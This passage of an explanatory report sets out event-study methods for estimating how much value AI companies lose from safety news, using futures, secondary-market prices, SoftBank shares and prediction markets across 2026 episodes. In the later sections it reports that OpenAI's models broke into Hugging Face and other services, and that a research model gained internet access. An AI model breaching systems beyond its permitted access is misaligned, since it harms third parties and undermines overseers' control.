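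Comparing several exchanges is an easy way to catch a manipulated price, but it works only if their prices are independent. During the SpaceX crash of 28 May, a similar contract on the exchange BingX fell from $2,525 to $1,270 in the same seven minutes. Protos describes it as a Ventuals contract too, so the two prices were not independent.

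## Telling a reaction to safety news from ordinary price movement

Suppose a perpetual future on OpenAI falls by 9% on the day a newspaper reports a safety failure, and several independent exchanges show the same fall. The price is probably genuine, but the report may not have caused the fall. AI shares in general may have dropped that day, or the contract may often move that much for no clear reason. Economists check both possibilities with an event study. They compare the price change with the change they would expect without the news, then estimate how often a gap that large occurs by chance.

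### Abnormal returns

An abnormal return is the part of a price change that market and sector movements do not explain. MacKinlay (1997), in *Event Studies in Economics and Finance*, sets out the standard calculation:

Abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Beta (β) is the percentage by which the price usually moves when the market moves by 1%, and alpha (α) is the price's average change when the market doesn't move. Researchers estimate both from a period before the event, such as the previous 120 trading days. If OpenAI's contract has a beta of 1.5 and an alpha of zero, and AI shares fell by 3% on the day of the report, the contract would normally have fallen by 4.5%. The remaining 4.5% of its fall is the abnormal return. For a company worth $852 billion, that is about $38 billion, and an observer would still have to subtract any direct costs.

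Adjusting for overall market movement makes the estimate of a stock's reaction to news more precise. MacKinlay studied 600 earnings announcements by 30 large US companies, and the adjustment cut the margin of error for reactions to bad news by a quarter.

Few proxies have the history this method needs. Trade.xyz's first five pre-listing contracts lasted 25 days at most, which is too short to estimate a reliable beta. The usual fallback is to assume a beta of 1 and an alpha of zero, which MacKinlay recommends only when there is no alternative. In the example, this assumption would give an abnormal fall of 6%, or $51 billion, overstating the loss by a third. Stock markets are also closed when news breaks at a weekend. Hyperliquid hosts perpetual futures on stock indices, as Ved notes, and these can stand in for the market until Monday.

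An observer using prediction markets has to convert the odds on contracts at different valuation thresholds into an implied company valuation before and after the news, because a contract's drop from 60 to 50 cents doesn't mean that the company lost a sixth of its value. Funding rounds and tender offers happen too rarely for this method to work.

### The smallest loss that anyone could detect

Let σ be the standard deviation of the abnormal return over the chosen window when there is no important news. If these returns follow a bell curve, 5% of them lie more than 1.96σ from zero. An observer who treats anything larger as a reaction will therefore raise a false alarm in 5% of windows without important news.

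A true loss of exactly 1.96σ would still escape notice half the time, because noise is as likely to shrink the measured fall as to enlarge it. To be detected 80% of the time, a loss has to exceed the threshold by another 0.84σ. This gives the minimum detectable effect, the smallest true price change that a measure could reliably tell apart from its usual noise:

Minimum detectable effect = (1.96 + 0.84) × σ = 2.8σ

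The table applies the formula to a one-day window and converts the result into dollars for a company worth $852 billion. The last three rows use the volatility that Arrakis Finance measured on Trade.xyz. Those figures include market-wide movements, so abnormal returns would be somewhat less noisy.

| Measure | Daily noise | Smallest detectable loss | For an $852 billion company |
|---|---|---|---|
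| Listed share in favourable conditions (MacKinlay's assumption) | 2% | 5.6% | $48 billion |
| Fast proxy for OpenAI (assumed) | 4% | 11.2% | $95 billion |
| SpaceX contract (measured) | 3.1% | 8.8% | $75 billion |
| Quantinuum contract (measured) | 9.9% | 27.8% | $237 billion |
| Cerebras contract (measured) | 14.8% | 41.3% | $352 billion |

A longer window captures slower reactions but also more noise. If each day's movement is independent of the last, noise grows with the square root of the number of days. Over five days, daily noise of 4% becomes 8.9%, and the smallest detectable loss rises to 25%, or $213 billion. That is more than the combined $152.5 billion lost by all 384 companies in Karpoff and colleagues' sample.

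With 4% noise, the threshold for a single day is 7.8%, so the 4.5% abnormal fall in the example would not count as a reaction. MacKinlay calculated that at this noise level, a test of one event has an 8% chance of detecting a true 2% effect, compared with a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no effect. He concluded that tests of single events are unlikely to be useful.

Losses that pass the threshold tend to be overestimated. Suppose a scandal truly lowers a company's value by 5%, or $43 billion. The observer will report a loss only if noise pushes the measured fall beyond 7.8%, so any reported loss will be at least $67 billion.

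Averaging over several events partly cancels the noise. Five comparable events reduce the smallest detectable average loss from 11.2% to 5%, and detecting an average loss of 2% would take about 32. The events must not overlap in time, and the observer must choose them without looking at the price changes.

Real prices also make large jumps more often than a bell curve would predict, as in the false SpaceX crash on Ventuals. A safer check is to compare the event day with 100 ordinary days and count it as a reaction only if its move would be among the five largest in either direction.

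### Undoing the smoothing in slow proxies

Some proxies reflect only part of a loss at first because whoever calculates them blends new information with the old figure. A common model of this is:

Observed change = θ × true change + (1 − θ) × previous observed change

Theta (θ) lies between 0 and 1, and a lower value means the proxy reacts more slowly. Morningstar's filter for blending two suppliers' prices follows the same equation if *K* is constant, with *K* in place of θ. The table traces a true loss of 10% in the first quarter, assuming θ is 0.4 and there is no other news.

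| Quarter | True change | Observed change | Observed loss so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −10% | 0.4 × −10% = −4.0% | 4.0% |
| 2 | 0 | 0.6 × −4.0% = −2.4% | 6.4% |
| 3 | 0 | 0.6 × −2.4% = −1.4% | 7.8% |
| 4 | 0 | 0.6 × −1.4% = −0.9% | 8.7% |

After a year, 13% of the loss is still missing. Someone who looked only at the first quarter would put the loss at 4%.

Property researchers have long worked on this problem because appraisers rely on their own earlier valuations. Geltner (1993), in *Estimating Market Values from Appraised Values without Assuming an Efficient Market*, developed a way to recover the underlying market values from an index of appraisals. Getmansky, Lo and Makarov (2004), in *An Econometric Model of Serial Correlation and Illiquidity in Hedge-Fund Returns*, examined why a hedge fund's return often resembles that of the previous period. They found that the most likely reason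 was that the funds held assets that rarely trade, and they warned that reported returns understate such funds' volatility. With a θ of 0.4, reported volatility would be half the true figure.

The two approaches spread a loss over time differently. *True risk of illiquid investments* (Agering, 2018) explains that Getmansky and colleagues treat each reported return as a weighted average of the current true return and a fixed number of earlier ones. If the weights were 50%, 30% and 20%, a 10% loss would appear in full as successive falls of 5%, 3% and 2%. In the table, the reported loss gets closer to the full amount but never quite reaches it.

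Rearranging the equation undoes the smoothing:

True change = [observed change − (1 − θ) × previous observed change] ÷ θ

For the first quarter, this gives −4% ÷ 0.4 = −10%. The 2.4% fall observed in the second quarter is exactly what the first quarter's fall would lead to, so the formula correctly gives zero.

The correction magnifies any error in the data. Suppose each observed change contains an independent error of about one percentage point. Dividing by 0.4 multiplies the error by 2.5, and the previous quarter's error adds to it, so the corrected change is off by about 2.9 points. That error alone would hide any loss smaller than about 8%. Hoesli's *Robust Desmoothed Real Estate Returns* adds a filter to prevent the extreme values such corrections can create.

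A wrong θ also distorts the estimates. An observer who uses 0.3 when the true value is 0.4 would calculate a loss of 13.3% in the first quarter and a gain of 1.3% in the second, a recovery that never happened. The simplest estimate of 1 − θ is the correlation between each quarter's change and the previous quarter's. Using 19 years of data, Agering found a correlation of 0.41 for an index of 1,455 US private equity funds, and correcting for it raised the index's volatility from 5.3% to 7.5% a quarter. With only eight quarters of marks for one AI company, the margin of error on the estimated correlation would be about 0.7 either way, wide enough to allow almost any θ.

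The correction is especially unsuited to an individual fund's mark, which tends to stay the same for a quarter or more and then jump. If a fund left its mark alone in the quarter of a scandal and cut it by 10% in the next, the formula would show a 25% fall followed by a 15% rebound. The correction makes more sense for an average of many fund families or for a composite price that a data firm is known to smooth. Gohs (2025) doubts that it works well even for property indices, because they contain several kinds of error that overlap and change over time.

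### Correcting for gaps between trades

Second-hand shares pose another problem because they may not trade on the day of the news. Suppose a company's shares trade at $100 on Monday and next trade at $94 on Thursday, after a scandal on Wednesday. AI shares fall by 1% on each of Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday, and the company's beta is 1. A data firm that fills the gap with Monday's price will show the whole 6% fall on Thursday. Subtracting Thursday's market fall leaves an abnormal loss of 5%. This overstates the loss because the price change covers three days of market movement and the calculation removes only one.

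Maynes and Rumsey (1993), in *Conducting event studies with thinly traded stocks*, proposed a trade-to-trade method that drops the days without trades. The observer compares the price change from Monday to Thursday with the market's change over the same period and finds an abnormal loss of 3%. Adding the abnormal returns for all three days in the filled-in series (+1%, +1% and −5%) gives the same answer. This fits Salotti's finding, in a doctoral thesis on event studies across many countries, that counting missing days as zero returns works about as well as leaving them out.

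Neither method can restore the missing information. The measurement still includes three days of noise, and the price may have fallen on Tuesday, before the scandal. For private shares, the observer should also date each trade by when the two sides agreed the price, since settlement comes weeks later. A price can also stay the same when shares change hands, perhaps because the seller needed cash. *Dealing with Trading Thinness in Event Studies* therefore refines the trade-to-trade method by analysing rises, falls and unchanged prices separately.

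Infrequent trading also makes beta look too low, because some of the market's movement reaches the price late. Elroy Dimson's 1979 correction, which Agering derives, relates each price change to the market's returns in earlier, current and later periods, and adds up the coefficients. Suppose a composite price for an AI company moves by 0.5% for every 1% market move in the same month, by another 0.4% a month later and by 0.3% the month after that. Its true beta is 1.2. If AI shares fell by 10% in June, the composite would fall by about 4% in July without further news, and an observer who ignored the delay could blame the drop on a July scandal.

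The correction hardly matters for actively traded listed shares, but in Agering's private equity data it raised beta from 0.50 to 0.72. It improves the estimate of normal returns but can't make the proxy respond faster to news about the company itself.

### Other causes of the same price change

An abnormal return includes the effect of everything the company did or suffered during the window. AI developers often publish safety findings on the day they release a model, and a scandal may break in the same week as revenue figures or talks about a funding round. If a safety report lowers the share price by 4% and strong sales raise it by 4%, the price won't change.

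A shorter window can separate two stories that arrive hours apart. Noise of 4% a day is about 0.8% an hour if people trade as actively as usual, so a one-hour window lowers the smallest detectable loss to 2.3%, or about $19 billion. But the first reaction may be too strong. On the day of the Challenger explosion, Lockheed was down about 5% by noon and recovered much of that by the close. When the exact time of the news is unclear, MacKinlay suggests a two-day window, which raises the smallest detectable loss in the 4% example to 15.8%.

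OpenAI and Anthropic respond to much of the same news, so each could serve as a benchmark for the other in place of the market, but a scandal at one can also affect the other. If OpenAI loses 5% and customers who leave it add 2% to Anthropic's value, the difference between the two is 7 percentage points, which overstates OpenAI's loss. If the scandal instead makes governments likely to restrict both companies and lowers Anthropic's value by 3%, the difference is only 2 percentage points, which understates OpenAI's loss.

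An index of AI shares has a milder form of this problem. Salotti points out that when news moves the index, subtracting the index removes part of the effect. An index for studying OpenAI should therefore give little weight to Anthropic or to large holders such as Microsoft and SoftBank. Any one scandal affects a broad technology index less, but such an index also explains less of OpenAI's normal price movement, so the estimate is noisier.

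Even the direction of the effect is uncertain. A report that a model can break into secure computer systems is bad news about safety, but it is also evidence to customers that the model is very capable. If investors add 6% for the ability and subtract 3% for the damage to the company's reputation, the price rises by 3% despite a reputational loss of $26 billion. Comparing the release with others that showed similar ability without a safety scare would help, though there may be very few. An observer who looks only for falls can use a lower threshold, which reduces the smallest detectable loss from 11.2% to 9.9%. This is legitimate only if they decide on it beforehand and treat any rise, however large, as no finding.

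### Why a price may not move at all

Investors may have partly expected the news. Suppose a safety failure would cut a share's value from $100 to $90, and traders already think there is a 60% chance that rumours of one are true. The share will trade at about $94, so confirmation lowers it by only 4.3%. If a prediction market had put the chance at 60%, an observer could calculate the full $10 loss by dividing the $4 fall by 0.4, the probability that the rumours were false. In MacKinlay's sample, companies with bad earnings news lost an average of 0.86% in the 20 trading days before the announcement, and another 0.88% over the announcement day and the day after. Measuring only those two days would miss about half of the fall.

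Investors may also have seen the news and not cared. That would fit the British evidence that share prices did not react when misconduct hurt only third parties. Or they may have cared but been unable to trade, because no shares were for sale or an exchange had capped the number of open positions.

Trading volume helps to interpret an unchanged price. Heavy trading suggests that people considered the news and disagreed about it or thought it unimportant. If nobody traded, the unchanged price is uninformative. The observer can also check how the proxy behaved after news that plainly mattered, such as a large correction to the company's revenue. If a composite price took six weeks to reflect the correction, its failure to move within days of a safety report doesn't show that investors ignored the report.

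### Combining several proxies

Combining two noisy measures of the same loss gives a better estimate than using one, provided the more reliable measure gets more weight. The standard method weights each measure by its precision, 1 ÷ σ², where σ is its noise. If one proxy has noise of 4% and another 8%, the weights are 80% and 20%. A measured fall of 6% on the first and 1% on the second then gives a combined estimate of 5%. The combined noise is 3.6%, so the smallest detectable loss falls only from 11.2% with the first proxy alone to 10% with both.

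This calculation assumes the errors are independent, but proxies for AI companies are often derived from one another. Agarwal and colleagues found that mutual funds valued unlisted shares at exactly the price of a funding round in 38% of their quarterly observations. Forge's composite price also uses funding rounds, Ventuals' reference price relied partly on data from private share sales, and Polymarket's ladders settle on Nasdaq Private Market's figures. If a fund mark, a composite price and a prediction market all trace back to the same March round, they count as one piece of evidence.

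Suppose four proxies each have noise of 4% and the correlation between any two is 0.8. The noise in their average is 3.7%, barely less than for one alone. An observer who treated the proxies as independent would calculate 2% and set the threshold at 3.9%, which would produce a false-alarm rate of about 29% instead of 5%.

SpaceX's contracts show that prices on different exchanges can agree closely and still be inaccurate. Early in the week of the listing, the prices fell into two clusters, with Trade.xyz close to OKX and Binance close to Aster, so the four exchanges provided closer to two independent estimates than four. Arrakis Finance found that by the morning of the listing the four prices were within 1.2% of each other, but all were at least 15% above the shares' opening price.

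Combining proxies also has a limit, even when they share no data. If the company's actual value moves by 3% a day for reasons unrelated to safety, every accurate proxy will include that movement. No number of proxies could then reliably detect a one-day loss smaller than 8.4%, or about $72 billion.

### A plan to fix before the event

An observer who sees the prices first can nearly always find a window or a control that produces a loss. Testing five independent proxies over two separate windows gives ten chances of a false alarm, and a 40% probability of at least one. The protection is to write down the method in advance. For OpenAI, a workable plan might be:

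1. **Event.** Decide what counts as safety news, and take the first public report as the starting time. Have someone who hasn't seen the prices list any other company news in the window.
2. **Window.** Use the 24 hours after the report for perpetual futures, and five days as a secondary check. For second-hand shares, compare the last sale agreed before the report with the first one agreed after it. For fund marks, use the next two quarter-ends.
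3. **Control.** Name the index, and estimate beta from the previous 120 trading days, leaving out days with major company news. Use a beta of 1 only if the proxy is too new.
4. **Proxies.** Choose one as the main test, with a named supplier and class of share, and name a replacement in case it closes, as Ventuals did. Group the others by the data they rely on and count each group once.
5. **Threshold.** Measure noise on ordinary days, set the threshold at 1.96σ and publish the minimum detectable effect. If all ten tests are to count equally, raise the threshold to 2.81σ. With 4% noise, the smallest detectable loss then becomes 14.6%.

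The plan should also commit the observer to publishing a range, whether or not the result passes the threshold. With 4% noise, a measured fall of 3% is compatible with a true change anywhere from a 10.8% loss to a 4.8% gain. For an $852 billion company, that is between a $92 billion loss and a $41 billion gain.

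## What the proxies showed in the safety episodes of 2026

Three episodes in 2026 produced the kind of news an event study needs. In February the US government punished Anthropic for keeping limits on the military use of its models. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, an open-source AI platform, and in August it paused some of its training. In September it paused training again while negotiating a funding round at a much higher price. The readings below do not isolate a reputational loss in any of these episodes, mostly because the readings are too far apart or too old.

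### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic refused to let the US military use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 5:01 p.m. on Friday 27 February to lift those limits. That day, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Casts Cloud of Doubt Over Anthropic’s AI Business* (2026), President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's software, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label it normally reserves for firms from hostile countries. Anthropic challenged the label in two federal courts on 9 March.

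Anthropic was in trouble for keeping a safety promise, so a fall in its value would not have been a penalty for breaking one. The episode is still a test of whether the proxies respond at all to bad news about an AI developer.

The direct costs looked small at first. Anthropic's defence contract was worth up to $200 million, but Bloomberg found that the Pentagon had paid only $2 million of it in the previous year. A new deal with the State Department was worth $19,000. Anthropic then gave a higher estimate in its lawsuits, warning that "hundreds of millions of dollars" of near-term revenue was in danger (Smalera, 2026, *Anthropic's $380B valuation has a new problem*).

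An observer can compare these sums with Anthropic's value by using the ratio of its valuation to its revenue. Investors had just valued the company at $380 billion when its annualised revenue was $14 billion, or about $27 of value for each dollar of revenue. The table probably overstates the cost because it assumes that lost revenue never returns and treats the full $200 million as a single year's income.

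| Yearly revenue lost | Loss of value | Share of $380 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $2 million (actual payments) | $0.05 billion | 0.01% |
| $200 million (contract ceiling) | $5.4 billion | 1.4% |
| $500 million (assumed from the lawsuits) | $13.6 billion | 3.6% |

A wider ban could have cost Anthropic much more. Hegseth wrote that no company doing business with the military could also do business with Anthropic, which would have cut it off from Amazon, one of its biggest partners. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI told Bloomberg that such a ban would be "a death blow", although he thought Hegseth's legal powers were much narrower. If investors saw a 5% chance of a ban that would halve Anthropic's value, they would have marked the company down by 2.5%, or $9.5 billion. That markdown counts as a direct cost because it reflects the expected cost of a government sanction.

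### What Anthropic's investors said and what buyers bid

For *Anthropic’s investors could be the key to ending its Pentagon standoff*, Mathews (2026) interviewed six Anthropic investors and found them divided. Jacques Tohme of Amerocap disagreed with the company's position. J.D. Russell of Alpha Funds was disappointed by the public quarrel but expected little damage, since it was "really just one contract". Patrick Hable of 3 Comma Capital thought the dispute would help the company by winning it supporters. Another investor told Bloomberg anonymously that some backers worried Anthropic would look hostile and anti-American.

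These statements probably understate the concern. Several investors told Bloomberg that venture capital firms were reluctant to criticise the company, partly because it was many firms' most valuable holding. Anyone who hopes to sell shares later also has a reason to sound calm. One of Mathews's six had recently sold, but she doesn't give the price or the reason.

The prices point the other way from the worries:

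| Date in 2026 | Measure | Reading for Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| 12 February | Funding round | $380 billion |
| About 10 March | Kalshi odds of listing before OpenAI | 72% |
| Early April | Bids for second-hand shares | About $600 billion |
| About three months after the round | Forge composite | About $1 trillion |

The April figure comes from *The Secondary*, a thesythesis.ai blog post that draws on Bloomberg's reporting and describes the bids as 50% above the February round. That percentage doesn't quite match the figure, since $600 billion is 58% above February's $380 billion. The Forge reading comes from a brief news summary, *Anthropic has surged to a trillion-dollar valuation on secondary markets, overtaking OpenAI*, and is best treated as approximate.

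thesythesis.ai concludes that buyers had already taken the Pentagon dispute into account and decided it mattered less than OpenAI's problems. The bids don't establish that much. Someone who offers $600 billion in April knows about the dispute and accepts the risk at that price, but he might have offered more without it. If the dispute had cost Anthropic 10% of its value, the bids would otherwise have been about $667 billion, and an observer who compared February with April would still have seen a large gain.

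The company was growing so fast that a loss of that size could go unnoticed. Its annualised revenue more than doubled between the government's orders and the disclosure that spring that it exceeded $30 billion. The dispute also brought in customers. Claude became the most downloaded app in the Apple and Android stores after the Pentagon signed a deal with OpenAI instead, and Anthropic told Mathews that new sign-ups set a record the following Monday. In the same week as the lawsuits, Microsoft added Claude technology to its Copilot office software. If consumers admired the refusal and some contractors feared the government, the dispute helped Anthropic's reputation with one group and hurt it with the other, and a share price would have shown only the net effect.

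The Kalshi reading, which gave Anthropic a 72% chance of listing before OpenAI, is even harder to use. A single reading can't show whether the odds changed, and the odds depended on OpenAI's plans as much as Anthropic's. Smalera thought the dispute could delay Anthropic's prospectus, because the company would have to describe the risk in it. But the odds might still have risen if OpenAI's listing had been delayed for unrelated reasons in the same week.

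### The change to Anthropic's own safety policy

On 24 February, three days before the government's orders, Anthropic also loosened its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules for developing dangerous models. The new version dropped a promise not to train more capable models unless the company could show in advance that its safeguards were adequate. This was much closer to the kind of broken promise that researchers studying reputational loss would want to examine.

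The dispute and the policy change both happened between the February and April prices, so comparing those prices can't separate their effects. Suppose an observer could remove the effect of Anthropic's growth and found that the rest of the news had lowered its value by 4%. The dispute might have lowered it by 6% while the looser policy raised it by 2%, or the dispute might have raised it by 1% while the looser policy lowered it by 5%. These two readings lead to opposite conclusions about whether investors punish a company for loosening such a policy.

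The policy change came on a Tuesday and the orders on a Friday, so a fast proxy could have helped separate the reactions to them. But the Pentagon's deadline was already approaching, so traders may have been adjusting their estimates all week, and some may have seen the policy change as a response to the same political pressure. In that case, even hourly prices would not have separated the two reactions.

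### The Hugging Face breach and its direct costs

News of the breach came out in stages over six weeks:

| Date in 2026 | News |
|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face reports a security incident |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its unreleased models caused it |
| 28 July | OpenAI reports that its agents breached four other services |
| 5 August | OpenAI staff describe the incident at a security conference |
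| 18 August | OpenAI announces a pause in some of its training |
| 26 August | The press covers OpenAI's technical report on missed warnings |

The choice of starting date affects the measured loss. Hugging Face's report gave outsiders no reason to sell OpenAI, so the first useful date is 21 July, when OpenAI said that its own models were responsible (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation*, 2026). Insiders may have known much earlier. OpenAI's report acknowledged that the company had seen warning signs in late May (Constantin, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, 2026). If insiders had been selling on that knowledge, prices on 20 July would already have included part of the loss.

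The clean-up was cheap for a company of OpenAI's size. Staff said they had used 3 million hours of computing time on specialised chips to investigate the incident. Three infrastructure experts consulted by Forlini (2026) for *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* estimated that this cost $4 million to $15 million, depending on the chips. OpenAI may have spent nothing extra if it took the chips from its research budget. Hugging Face also asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power, but OpenAI had not agreed to this by 27 July (Constantin, 2026, *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI*). If OpenAI had provided it all, the investigation and the computing power would together have cost at most $115 million, or about 0.013% of its $852 billion valuation.

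The training pause could have been much more expensive. Axios reported in August that it would last two weeks and cover some of OpenAI's reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. If investors want a return of 20% a year and the pause delays all of OpenAI's future profits by two weeks, the company would be worth about 0.8% less, a loss of $6.5 billion. This is an upper limit, because other training continued and OpenAI could keep selling its existing models, but it is more than 50 times the other two costs combined.

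Legal penalties are harder to estimate. Forlini notes that breaking into another company's systems is a crime when a person does it, but the law on AI agents is unclear. A fall in OpenAI's value might therefore have partly reflected the expected cost of lawsuits. But known direct costs were so small that an observer could have attributed most of any large fall that coincided with the episode to reputational damage or fear of future penalties.

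### Forge's unchanged price

Forge's October page for OpenAI gives the current price, $954.70, and the change over several periods. Subtracting each change from the current price gives the earlier prices, and Forge's *How to invest in OpenAI pre-IPO* gives another for 28 August. In the table, the dates of prices calculated by subtraction could be off by a day or so.

| Date in 2026 | Calculation | Price |
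|---|---|---|
| 13 April | $954.70 − $239.33 | $715.37 |
| 13 July | $954.70 − $232.85 | $721.85 |
| 28 August | Published price | $721.85 |
| 13 September | $954.70 − $232.85 | $721.85 |
| 6 October | $954.70 − $0.00 | $954.70 |
| 13 October | Published price | $954.70 |

Forge's price was $721.85 on both 13 July, before any news of the breach, and 28 August, after OpenAI's disclosure, the training pause and the technical report. Someone who didn't know how Forge calculates its price could easily conclude that investors were unconcerned.

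A price identical to the cent is better evidence that the figure was stale. If the price had been moving randomly by a typical 1% a day, after 46 days it would usually have been about $50 higher or lower, and the chance of it being at the same cent would have been roughly 1 in 10,000. The September figure makes a coincidence even less likely.

Good news didn't move Forge's price either. By 3 September OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship model, and Nvidia had agreed to buy Hugging Face for $13 billion, according to *Hugging Face goes from a ‘scrappy’ startup named after an emoji* (Forlini, 2026). ChatGPT had also suffered its second outage in three days. Investors are unlikely to have thought that none of these events, the breach, the pause, the new model or the outages, affected OpenAI's value. Forge's price then rose 32% within 23 days, so it had not been reflecting changes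 in investors' views in the meantime.

Forge's OpenAI price stayed the same throughout August, even though Forge (2026) wrote in an article that month that private market prices could now respond faster to new information because shares changed hands more often. The claim may still be true of the market as a whole.

A share price can go stale even when people want to buy. Forge says it calculates its price daily, but the result doesn't change without new inputs, which may have been scarce because few holders wanted to sell. Smalera (2026), in *OpenAI's at $852B. Employees still won't sell*, reported on 4 August that staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX were increasingly turning down chances to sell, and warned that quotes for such companies might reflect scarcity as much as opinions of the business. OpenAI was also buying shares from staff that month at a price it had set, which gave employees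 who wanted cash less reason to use a marketplace.

Caplight's July valuation of $933 billion is a better starting point because it was still changing when Business Insider reported it, shortly before OpenAI's disclosure. Even so, comparing it with a Caplight valuation from a month later could still have hidden a reputational loss. At the spring's growth rate of 20% a quarter, OpenAI would have gained about 6% in that month without the breach, enough to offset a 5% loss.

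Mutual fund marks are too infrequent to substitute for a share price. A fund that reports its holdings quarterly would have published marks for 30 June and 30 September. The breach, both training pauses, the release of GPT-6 Astra and the start of talks on a new funding round all fell at least partly between those dates.

### SoftBank's shares after the disclosure

SoftBank's share price can't go stale in the same way, because its shares trade daily in Tokyo. OpenAI made its disclosure on 21 July in the United States, almost certainly after that day's Tokyo session ended, so the first session to examine is 22 July.

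The wider market moved little on 22 July. The Nikkei index of large Japanese companies closed at 66,232.19 on 21 July, according to Xinhua's *Tokyo stocks end higher on chip share gains* (2026). On 23 July it rose 307 points to 66,422.60, according to News On Japan's *Nikkei Rebounds as Chip Buying Offsets Yen and Oil Worries*. These figures imply a close of 66,115.60 on 22 July, down 0.2% from the day before, so market movement would explain very little of any large change in SoftBank's price that day.

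SoftBank's volatility is the larger obstacle. The table shows some of its biggest moves in 2026, several measured during trading rather than at the close.

| Date in 2026 | SoftBank's shares | News that day |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | −12.5% at the lowest point | Oracle and OpenAI drop plans to expand a data centre |
| 26 June | More than −12% | OpenAI may delay its listing to 2027 |
| 17 July | About −11% | AI shares fall around the world |
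| 24 July | −6% | Japanese chip shares fall |
| 31 July | +14% | Asian shares rise |

SoftBank, OpenAI's best-known listed investor, fell 11% on 17 July, one day after Hugging Face reported the breach. An observer who used 16 July as the event date could mistake this for a reaction to the breach, but OpenAI had not yet said that its models were involved. Webull's *SoftBank Tumbles 11% as Global AI Sell-Off Triggers 'Another Wipeout'* (2026) attributes the fall to a worldwide retreat from AI companies, and SoftBank's US-traded shares had already lost 6% on Thursday 16 July.

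A five-day window starting on 22 July would have the opposite problem, because it would include SoftBank's 6% fall on 24 July, which could be mistaken for a delayed reaction to the disclosure. However, the chip-equipment maker Advantest fell 6.1% and the memory maker Kioxia 4.8% that morning, according to *日本芯片相关股票大幅下跌，铠侠股价下跌4.8%，软银集团下跌6.0%* (2026) in the Chinese business newspaper 每日经济新闻. SoftBank fell only about half a percentage point more than their average. A week later it was up 14% in early trading, according to the same newspaper's *软银集团股价上涨14%* (2026).

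SoftBank's shares are normally less volatile than they were on these days. But even if their daily noise were 4%, an observer could reliably detect only a true fall of about 11% or more. If OpenAI made up half of SoftBank's value, OpenAI would have to lose about 22% of its own value, or $191 billion, to cause a fall that large.

The June fall shows that SoftBank's shareholders respond to news about OpenAI, but their response doesn't reveal OpenAI's value. Quartz (2026) linked the drop to a *New York Times* report that OpenAI might wait until 2027 to list. If OpenAI was half of SoftBank's value, a 12% fall would imply that the delay had cut OpenAI's value by 24%, which is implausible. SoftBank's debts are a better explanation. Five days later, SoftBank borrowed $10 billion to make the July payment it had promised OpenAI in February. A lender or shareholder might worry about how SoftBank would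 repay such loans if it couldn't sell OpenAI shares on a public market, even if OpenAI's business was doing well.

### Daily prices from futures and prediction markets

Ventuals closed its OpenAI contract five weeks before the disclosure, so its prices can't show how traders reacted to the breach or to either pause. Two other markets opened early enough to capture any reaction. Binance (2026) announced an OpenAI perpetual future on 26 May, a week after Polymarket launched its valuation ladders. Their records for the hours around 21 July and 18 August would be a better test than any of the readings above, if people were trading.

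An observer using Binance's contract would have to rely on its price alone. According to Block Scholes, Binance fixes the funding payment on its pre-listing contracts at 0.005% every eight hours, or about 5.5% a year, always from buyers to sellers. The payment therefore can't reveal a rush to bet against the company, as funding payments normally would.

If Nasdaq Private Market's valuation, which settles the Polymarket contracts, was close to Caplight's $933 billion in mid-July, the $900 billion contract had already paid out, and bad news could not have lowered its price. The $1 trillion contract and any contracts on a fall in valuation would then have been more useful for gauging reputational loss.

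Investors who already knew about the breach might have welcomed the pause announced on 18 August as a sign that OpenAI was fixing the problem, or disliked it because rivals would catch up. They might also have inferred that the problem was worse than they had thought. A small price change could mean that these reactions cancelled out.

Using Anthropic as a control for OpenAI would have hidden any loss of value that the two companies shared. After the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic searched its own records and found three unrelated cases in which its AI had done the same thing, according to Forlini, who calls it an industry-wide problem. Forlini also reports that many people praised OpenAI for its openness, which may have limited the damage. She expects OpenAI's handling of the affair to affect its eventual listing price, but the listing will not happen until 2027 at the earliest.

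### The pause during OpenAI's funding talks

OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It gave those dates in a November post, *Managing frontier AI risk*. An event study would need the date investors learned of the pause, which may have been different. Investors negotiating a funding round can question a company in private, so some may have heard before the public did.

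The earlier method gives a rough limit on the direct cost. If investors require a 20% annual return, delaying all future profits by 11 days would lower OpenAI's value by 0.6%, or about $7 billion at the $1.2 trillion valuation investors were offering in mid-September.

Forge's price for OpenAI rose by more than 50 times that percentage, from $721.85 a week before the pause began to $954.70 five days after it ended. The whole 32% increase could have come before, during or after the pause, so it isn't evidence that halting its most advanced research made OpenAI more valuable.

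The funding talks are a much more likely cause of the jump. Dividing the $1.2 trillion offer by the March share count gives about $969 a share, only 1.5% above Forge's new price. Forge's price had apparently caught up with a whole summer of change at once, to roughly what investors were reportedly willing to pay. The same jump would hide any loss from the Hugging Face breach.

Some of the other news that month was bad, including Sam Altman's decision not to list in 2026 and the lower revenue figures. A price that rises by a third in such a month is a poor measure of a pause's effect, because investors had stronger reasons than the pause to raise or lower their valuations.

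The round itself gave a firmer price of $992.06 a share, according to Forge's *Browse actively traded companies*, which dates the round to 6 November. That is 44% above the March price and 4% above Forge's October estimate. March's share count would have implied a 47% rise since March, but the number of shares had grown. The 11% cut in OpenAI's asking price that autumn does not measure a penalty for the pause, because AI valuations fell more widely.

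By early December, Forge listed OpenAI's composite price as "Not available". Anyone comparing the next safety failure with the episodes of 2026 would have to use a different supplier of price data.
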